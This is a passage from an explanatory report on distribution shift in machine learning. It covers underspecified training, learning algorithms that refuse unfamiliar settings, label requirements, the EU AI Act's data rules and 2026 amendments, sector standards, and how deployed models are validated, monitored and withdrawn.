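- If the weather matches the label perfectly in training but all the new photographs show snow, the weather makes them unlike any training photograph, while the shapes are familiar. Unlabelled new photographs are enough to rule it out.
- If the new photographs show tanks in sunshine and empty forest under cloud, both features are familiar and give opposite answers. The Army needs labels, but one reliable label would settle the matter.

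Real developers rarely have such a short list of features, or any assurance that the right one is on it.

### Equally good models that behave differently

The training procedure also adds uncertainty. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave differently on new data, and their held-out scores provide no basis for choosing among them.

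They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/T, where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and T is how many days the infection lasts. Early case counts reveal only this rate, not β and T separately. For example, β = 0.3 with T = 10 and β = 0.7 with T = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early data. But the ten-day infection peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the two-day infection with about 4.5%.

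To look for the same problem in image classifiers, the researchers trained 50 networks on ImageNet. The design and data were identical, and only the random seed differed, which sets such things as the starting weights. They then tested all 50 on standard images, on severely distorted ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks, in percentage points |
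|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The networks scored almost the same on standard images. On pixelated ones, the range within two standard deviations of the average score was about 15% to 24%. A network's score on standard images did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones. The largest differences came from artificial distortions, since the spread on ObjectNet was only about twice that on standard images. A larger network, which the researchers had pretrained on a much bigger collection, was more accurate, but its score still varied by 1.9 points on images with changed contrast, compared with 0.1 on standard images.

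The seed can also affect which shortcuts a model uses. The researchers made 100 versions of BERT for judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. They also measured how closely each version's associations between jobs and gender followed the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

The 50 networks all trained on the same ImageNet images, so an audit of those images would have given the same result for every network. Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as the data. They can also train several models and compare their answers, which can warn of unfamiliar data even when the new data has no labels. Pairs of the ImageNet networks gave different answers for 16% of standard images and 51% of ObjectNet images, which suggests that the ObjectNet images were unfamiliar in some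 way. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because models that have all learned the same shortcut will give the same wrong answer.

### Algorithms that can refuse

If no algorithm can succeed in every new setting, it might at least detect the settings where it can't be relied on. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, developed this idea. Their algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs, then either supplies a classifier or refuses. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

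- Soundness: if it supplies a classifier, the classifier's error on the new data is at most ε, a limit set in advance.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it doesn't refuse.

The second condition prevents an algorithm from meeting the first by always refusing. The new inputs can have any distribution, but in the basic version, the correct answers for both the training data and the new inputs must follow a single rule from a known class.

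The simplest such class is the halfspaces, rules that label inputs "yes" on one side of a flat boundary and "no" on the other. In two dimensions, suppose the boundary is a line through a known point, and the training data determine its angle to within one degree either way. The lines that remain possible disagree only about inputs in two wedges, each two degrees wide. The wedges cover 4 of the 360 degrees around the point, so if the training inputs are spread evenly in all directions, about 1% of them fall inside.

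The algorithm then counts how many new inputs fall inside the wedges, which doesn't require labels for those inputs. If about 1% fall inside, it can safely supply a classifier, because misclassifying all of them would add only one percentage point to the error. If 30% fall inside, it doesn't supply one.

Another method compares averages, such as the mean of each attribute and of products of attributes, between the training and new inputs. If the averages differ too much, the method makes no predictions. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data, and the matching averages ensure that the polynomial's error is about the same on the new data.

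This solution depends heavily on the single-rule assumption. Suppose the new inputs match the training inputs exactly but their correct answers have changed. Completeness then requires the algorithm to accept, even though its classifier may be badly wrong. The algorithm can detect changes in the inputs that matter, but it can't detect that the correct answers have changed. For such cases, Klivans and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, that the error is at most a multiple of λ, plus ε, and they prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

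### How far this is from large networks

The guarantees also require the training inputs to have a convenient distribution. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks, which make up the last two rows below. In the table, d is the number of input attributes:

| Class of rules | Assumption about the training inputs | Running time |
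|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a boundary through the origin | A standardised single-peaked distribution of a certain family, such as a bell curve | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, no label errors | Standard bell curve in every direction | d to a power that grows with log(1/ε) |
| All halfspaces, label errors allowed | As above, or independent yes/no attributes with equal odds | Roughly d to the power 1/ε² |
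| Decision trees of size s | Independent yes/no attributes with equal odds | d to a power that grows with log(s/ε) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units | Bounded, with a technical limit on extreme values | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Networks of depth t with k units in the first hidden layer | As above | Polynomial in d, multiplied by roughly 2 to the power k√k × 2ᵗ⁻¹/ε |

A polynomial running time is usually manageable, but the others soon become impossible. With 100 attributes and an ε of 0.1, the estimate for halfspaces with label errors is about 100¹⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants. For a general network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the estimate in the last row includes a factor of about 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The network results also assume fixed limits on the sizes of the weights. A large language model has billions of weights and many layers, and its input is text, which nobody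 would expect to follow any of these distributions.

Faster algorithms may exist for some of these classes, but *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) proves limits for algorithms that work from approximate averages over the data, a broad type that includes common uses of gradient descent. No efficient algorithm of this type can give the guarantee for all halfspaces if the training data may consist almost entirely of one label. Even when both labels are well represented, none can give it for every rule that combines two halfspaces.

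Developers also can't simply drop the assumption about the training inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient algorithm without it, even just for halfspaces, would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. They proved this by linking the method to a different approach, in which the algorithm refuses individual inputs instead of a whole setting. Without assumptions about the training inputs, an efficient algorithm for either approach can be converted into an efficient algorithm for the other.

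Refusing individual inputs is often more useful. In the example with 20% unfamiliar inputs, a model that passed exactly those cases to a person would be 95% accurate on the rest, as long as the familiar inputs still have the same correct answers. The same researchers found an efficient method for halfspaces that needs no assumption about the training inputs if the algorithm can obtain the labels of inputs it chooses.

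### How many new labels are enough?

Labelling data from the new setting is the most general solution, because it works for a model of any size and requires no assumption about how the setting has changed. Measuring overall accuracy takes a modest amount of labelling. For example, a group of hospitals could label 1,000 random scans.

More detailed guarantees require more labels. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied classifiers that return a set of plausible answers when they are unsure. A developer might want the set to include the correct answer at least 90% of the time for every diagnosis, not just on average. Returning every diagnosis would achieve this without any labels but would be useless. To keep the sets small, the developer has to choose a threshold for including each diagnosis.

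Han and colleagues proved that labelled training data and unlimited unlabelled inputs can't determine these thresholds in general. Their proof again uses two situations with the same observable data, but these two require different thresholds. A method that covers both has to return unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

They also calculated how many new labels are enough. For K classes and thresholds accurate to within ε, the number of labels per class grows in proportion to

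log K / ε²

so halving the permitted error takes four times as many. They proved that, for a plan that fixes the number of labels per class in advance, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their procedure also needs a minimum number of labels before it can set any useful threshold. For 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, the formula gives 57 labels per class for ten diagnoses and 101 for 1,000 diagnoses.

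The count needed per class rises slowly, but finding that many cases of a rare diagnosis can take a very large random sample. The labels also describe only the setting they came from. If the hospital later replaces its scanners, the old labels are past data too, and the developer again needs either an assumption or new labels.

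## What do laws and standards require, and how is the remaining risk handled?

No check on training data can guarantee a model's results, so any rule about data has to set how much checking is enough. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include software for decisions about jobs, education and policing, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. Providers, the Act's term for the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, must meet the data requirements in Article 10.

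### What Article 10 asks for

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. (Validation data here means examples for tuning a model, not data for external validation.) The data must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". The Commission's original 2021 proposal lacked the qualifications "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", so few real datasets could have met it. The summary that the Commission now prints above the article also omits them, although it carries a note that it isn't legally binding.

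The article doesn't specify whether "representative" means proportional representation or coverage, meaning enough members of each group to train and test on. It requires "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people the system is meant for, and requires providers to consider the geographical, behavioural and functional setting. A provider could reasonably read these requirements either way.

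The provider writes the intended purpose, which determines the target population. The AI Act defines this purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that sells an X-ray classifier only for use on adults with two makes of scanner needs data on those adults and scanners. These limits give a regulator a claim to check, but they protect patients only if hospitals respect them.

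Providers may also meet the requirements by combining datasets, even if none would meet them alone. This makes sense when one hospital has few elderly patients and another has many. But the combined data can have the right proportions overall and still contain a shortcut that neither dataset had, as the pneumonia detector's training data did.

Article 10 also lists practices that providers must follow. Several of them bear directly on failures described earlier:

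| Duty | Failure on which it bears |
|---|---|
| Document how the data were collected and where they came from | COVID-19 networks whose infected and uninfected patients came from different sources |
| State what the data are supposed to measure | The health algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness |
| Look for biases that could harm health, infringe rights or discriminate, especially where outputs affect future inputs | Arrest records from heavily policed districts |
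| Identify gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | Two widowed Hispanic people in a dataset of 6,889 defendants |

Somebody at the health algorithm's developer would have had to write down the assumption that cost is a measure of the need for care, and a colleague might have objected. However, the article does not prescribe an audit method, such as G-AUDIT, or a minimum number of examples. An examiner who had never thought of chest drains could carry out all four duties conscientiously and still miss the drains. Labels must meet the same requirements as the rest of the data, according to the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*.

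### The 2026 amendments

Regulation 2026/1744 amended the Act to postpone its high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text.

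Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption handles distribution shift poorly, since a model can become less accurate when its patients or applicants change, even if its design stays the same.

The amendments also moved the rules on sensitive personal data into a new Article 4a. European law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as race, religion and health, which makes it hard to check whether a system treats racial groups differently. Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also secure the data, keep it from other parties,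 explain in writing why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Article 4a gives other developers and users of AI the same permission but doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

Permission does not help if nobody recorded the attribute, and most of Yang and colleagues' X-ray collections lacked data on race. The deletion rule also means that a company that has closed a racial gap may have to collect the records again to check whether the gap has returned. Taken literally, the ban on access by other parties would also stop a company from giving the records to an outside auditor.

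Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, not to language models in general. If a company builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model, the Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and access the company needs to comply. It's hard to see how the company could establish that trillions of tokens, chosen by somebody else and mostly undisclosed, are representative of job applicants. It could more easily test the finished tool on a sample of real applications.

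### Standards still in draft

Engineers need more detail than the Act's phrase "sufficiently representative" gives them. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing a standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, and one on bias, prEN 18283. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. VDE, a German engineering association, expects companies to turn to these two standards first when complying with the Act.

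The first will define ways to measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters hoped to send both to the Commission by 15 June, before public comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) gives a draft date of November, which may only be a plan. A related draft on risk management is further along. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German comment period from 11 September to 11 November.

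The bias standard covers bias that the provider or user did not intend, judged against their own specification. On a narrow reading, this could miss the health algorithm, which accurately predicted cost, as its developers had specified. *Standardised bias?* questions how far standards bodies can settle matters of fundamental rights.

The committee responsible for these standards has faced the problem of representativeness in its own survey. When it surveyed its participants in 2025, 146 of the 195 eligible people replied, and ETUC reports that even this sample might not be representative. That caution is justified because, if half of the respondents gave a particular answer, the share among all 195 could be anywhere from 37% to 63%, depending on how the other 49 would have answered.

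### Medical devices, aircraft and cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. In 2021, it and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles for machine learning in devices. They include making datasets representative of the intended patients and keeping test data independent of training data. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers explain how their data represent those patients, report performance for subgroups, and tell users about known limitations. The subgroup results add useful information because a model can perform poorly for a group even when the dataset includes many of its members.

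Aircraft and cars are largely outside Article 10, although the 2026 amendments require the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aviation. Aviation engineers are used to checking software instruction by instruction, but Delseny and colleagues point out that data essentially determine what a trained network does. In its 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore asks applicants to define a system's operating conditions and then verify that the data are complete and representative for those conditions.

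Car makers can use the international standards ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024). ISO 21448 classifies driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous situations directly and use road trials and simulation to search for unknown ones. Some will remain undiscovered, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

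| Framework | Status | Evidence that the data are representative | Role of stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Binding once the duties start | Required, to a "sufficient" degree | The intended purpose narrows the population, but admitting a gap does not excuse it |
| FDA draft guidance | Recommendation | Requested, with subgroup results | Manufacturers disclose limitations to users |
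| European aviation concept paper | Guidance | Requested for the defined operating conditions | Operation stays within those conditions |
| ISO standards for cars | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | One part of a wider safety argument | The argument can accept some remaining risk |

None of the four asks a developer to prove that a dataset contains no hidden bias.

### A safety argument about data

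A safety argument sets out a claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) starts its argument about data with the claim that the data for developing, testing and verifying the model are sufficient. The two supporting claims are that the developers' requirements for the data are sufficient and that the data satisfy them.

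Ashmore and colleagues, whose guidance also comes from the York programme, group the desired properties of data under four headings. A hospital group could use them to write requirements for a pneumonia detector:

| Property | Possible requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | All scans are of adults, from scanner models the hospitals use | Patient records and image files |
| Complete | At least 300 scans for every combination of diagnosis, hospital and department | Counts |
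| Balanced | At least a fifth of the training scans show pneumonia | Counts |
| Accurate | Two radiologists confirm at least 95% of labels in a random sample | Their readings |

"Balanced" describes the dataset alone, while "complete" describes it in relation to the conditions of use. The two can conflict with each other and with the true proportions, so the hospitals would have to explain their choices.

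It's fairly easy to check that these scans meet these requirements, but much harder to establish that the requirements are sufficient. If nobody had thought to list the department, the scans could meet every requirement and the network could still use the department as a shortcut, as it could have done at Mount Sinai. The argument would then be logically valid but rest on the false claim that the requirements are sufficient.

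Separating the two claims at least shows a reviewer where to look. Anyone who knows the hospitals can ask why the list includes scanner models but not departments, without retraining a network or reading any code. Ashmore and colleagues also recommend a separate dataset that an independent team can use to verify the model. That team is more likely to notice an omission if it draws up its own list of requirements, because a team working from the developers' list will probably repeat their mistakes.

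### Datasheets and false comfort

A datasheet is a document that explains why a dataset was made, what it contains, how the data were collected and cleaned, and what the dataset is suitable for. Much of this can't be learned from the data alone. For example, users of Sony AI's image benchmark can count the older women of African ancestry in it, but they can learn only from the datasheet that every participant had to pass an English test.

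Critics rightly object that documents like these can give false comfort, because a company can fill in every box and a buyer may take a thick file as proof that the data are sound. Some of the dataset papers that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard surveyed gave assurances about their data without giving a reason, even though the conference recommended a documentation template. According to VDE, a provider's data management report will serve as its central proof of compliance with the AI Act. This gives companies an incentive to produce a report that looks complete.

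Without documents, outsiders can't find the assumptions they might want to challenge, but documents help only if they are specific. A reviewer can't use "We examined the data for bias", but can find a gap in "We compared age, sex and scanner model with last year's patients, and did not record the department". Even a good datasheet leaves out whatever its writers didn't know, so the developer still needs to test the model where people will use it.

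### Testing at the new site

In local validation, a hospital tests the model on its own labelled cases before relying on it. This catches shortcuts that work elsewhere but fail at that hospital. For example, the NIH could have discovered, even without knowing the cause, that the pneumonia network trained at Mount Sinai did worse on NIH scans. A company can do the same with a language model by marking the model's answers to a random sample of customer requests.

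Local validation misses shortcuts that also work at the new site. A network that used the department to predict pneumonia would continue to benefit from that shortcut at Mount Sinai until the hospital reorganised its departments or replaced its machines. An ordinary random sample will also contain few patients from small groups, so testing the network on those groups requires extra cases. A fair result at the original hospital cannot replace this testing, because Yang and colleagues found that fairness often failed to carry over to new sites.

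In a silent trial, the software runs on live cases, but staff don't see its answers, which researchers later compare with the diagnoses. This can expose faults that don't appear in a tidy archive, such as missing files or one department's images arriving with inverted colours. Nobody acts on the answers, so mistakes do no harm during the trial, but the trial also can't measure whether doctors will trust the software too much or ignore it.

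Both methods describe only the period they cover. A trial of Shenouda and colleagues' COVID-19 classifier that ended in February 2021 would not have shown that the classifier performed worse on later patients.

### Unfamiliar inputs and referral

Once the system is in use, software can compare each new input with the training data and flag any that look unusual, or run several networks and flag inputs on which they disagree. These checks can catch new kinds of case, such as a child's scan sent to a model trained on adults. But false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If 10 of a day's 1,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest, it will flag about 58 scans, of which only eight are unfamiliar.

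The detector also misses failures on inputs that look ordinary. In the tank story, the photographs of empty forest were sunny, so a tank in sunshine might not have registered as unusual in a network that classified photographs by the weather. Comparing images also cannot detect a change in the correct answers alone, such as when doctors redefine a disease.

Flagged cases need to be handled another way, usually by a person. Many systems also refer cases in which the model has low confidence. If a model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 scans, and the 200 least confident answers contain 60 of them, referring those 200 leaves 40 mistakes among the other 800. The error rate on the scans that the model handles alone falls from 10% to 5%, provided that low confidence continues to predict mistakes.

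A model's confidence is least certain to reveal its errors when the data change. Garg and colleagues' confidence-based accuracy estimates, for instance, were much less reliable for unfamiliar subtypes. If only low-confidence cases are referred to a person, the model's confident errors will not be referred.

People make mistakes too, and a busy doctor who sees the model's answer first may agree with it without checking. People can also miss the same cases as the model. The original labels for the bone and joint X-rays left out many cases of degenerative joint disease, and sending more scans to people who label them the same way would not help.

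### Monitoring with fresh labels

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale under a written plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for it. The most direct way to find out whether a model still works is to keep drawing random cases, have experts label them, and count the mistakes. A plan that relied on complaints or incident reports would be much weaker, because many people never discover that a model was wrong about them.

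Suppose a hospital labels 200 random scans a month for a model with a 10% error rate, and investigates whenever it finds 29 or more mistakes. It will get a false alarm about once every three years. If the error rate rises to 15%, the hospital has roughly a 60% chance of noticing in the first month and about 95% within three. The hospital doesn't need to know what has changed, and the method works even when the inputs look the same as before.

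However, the hospital would be unlikely to notice for years if the model started failing on every member of a group that makes up 1% of patients. The overall error rate would rise from 10% to only about 10.9%, and the monthly sample would contain about two of these patients. Labelling extra cases from the group solves this if somebody has identified the group. When a type of failure is too rare to appear in the sample, the 3/n rule gives its highest plausible rate, which is 1.5% for 200 scans.

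The labels must also measure the right thing. Checks against a measure of illness could have exposed the health algorithm's bias, but monthly checks against patients' actual costs would not have.

A similar problem arises when the labels depend on the model's own decisions. If only patients flagged by the software get a second test, the cases it wrongly clears are never counted. The hospital also has to test a random sample of the cleared patients.

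### Withdrawal

Switching off a faulty system prevents further harm, but only once somebody has found the fault. At 1,000 scans a day, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% causes about 1,500 extra mistakes in the month before the first check. The hospital can shorten the delay by sampling weekly, and avoid arguments by deciding in advance which result will make it switch the system off.

Under the AI Act, withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching more users, while recall covers returning, disabling or taking out of service the copies that users already have. Withdrawal alone leaves patients exposed to any serious fault in the copies already in use.

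Switching a system off can also do harm, because it may still be helping most of the people it serves. A hospital that has let its radiologists go can't easily return to having doctors read every scan, so hospitals need to keep enough staff, and keep them in practice, to work without the system. Sometimes a narrower restriction is better, such as sending all scans from one new machine to a doctor until the developer has fixed the model. A company can disable a language model that runs on its own servers, but it has no practical way to recall weights that people have already downloaded.
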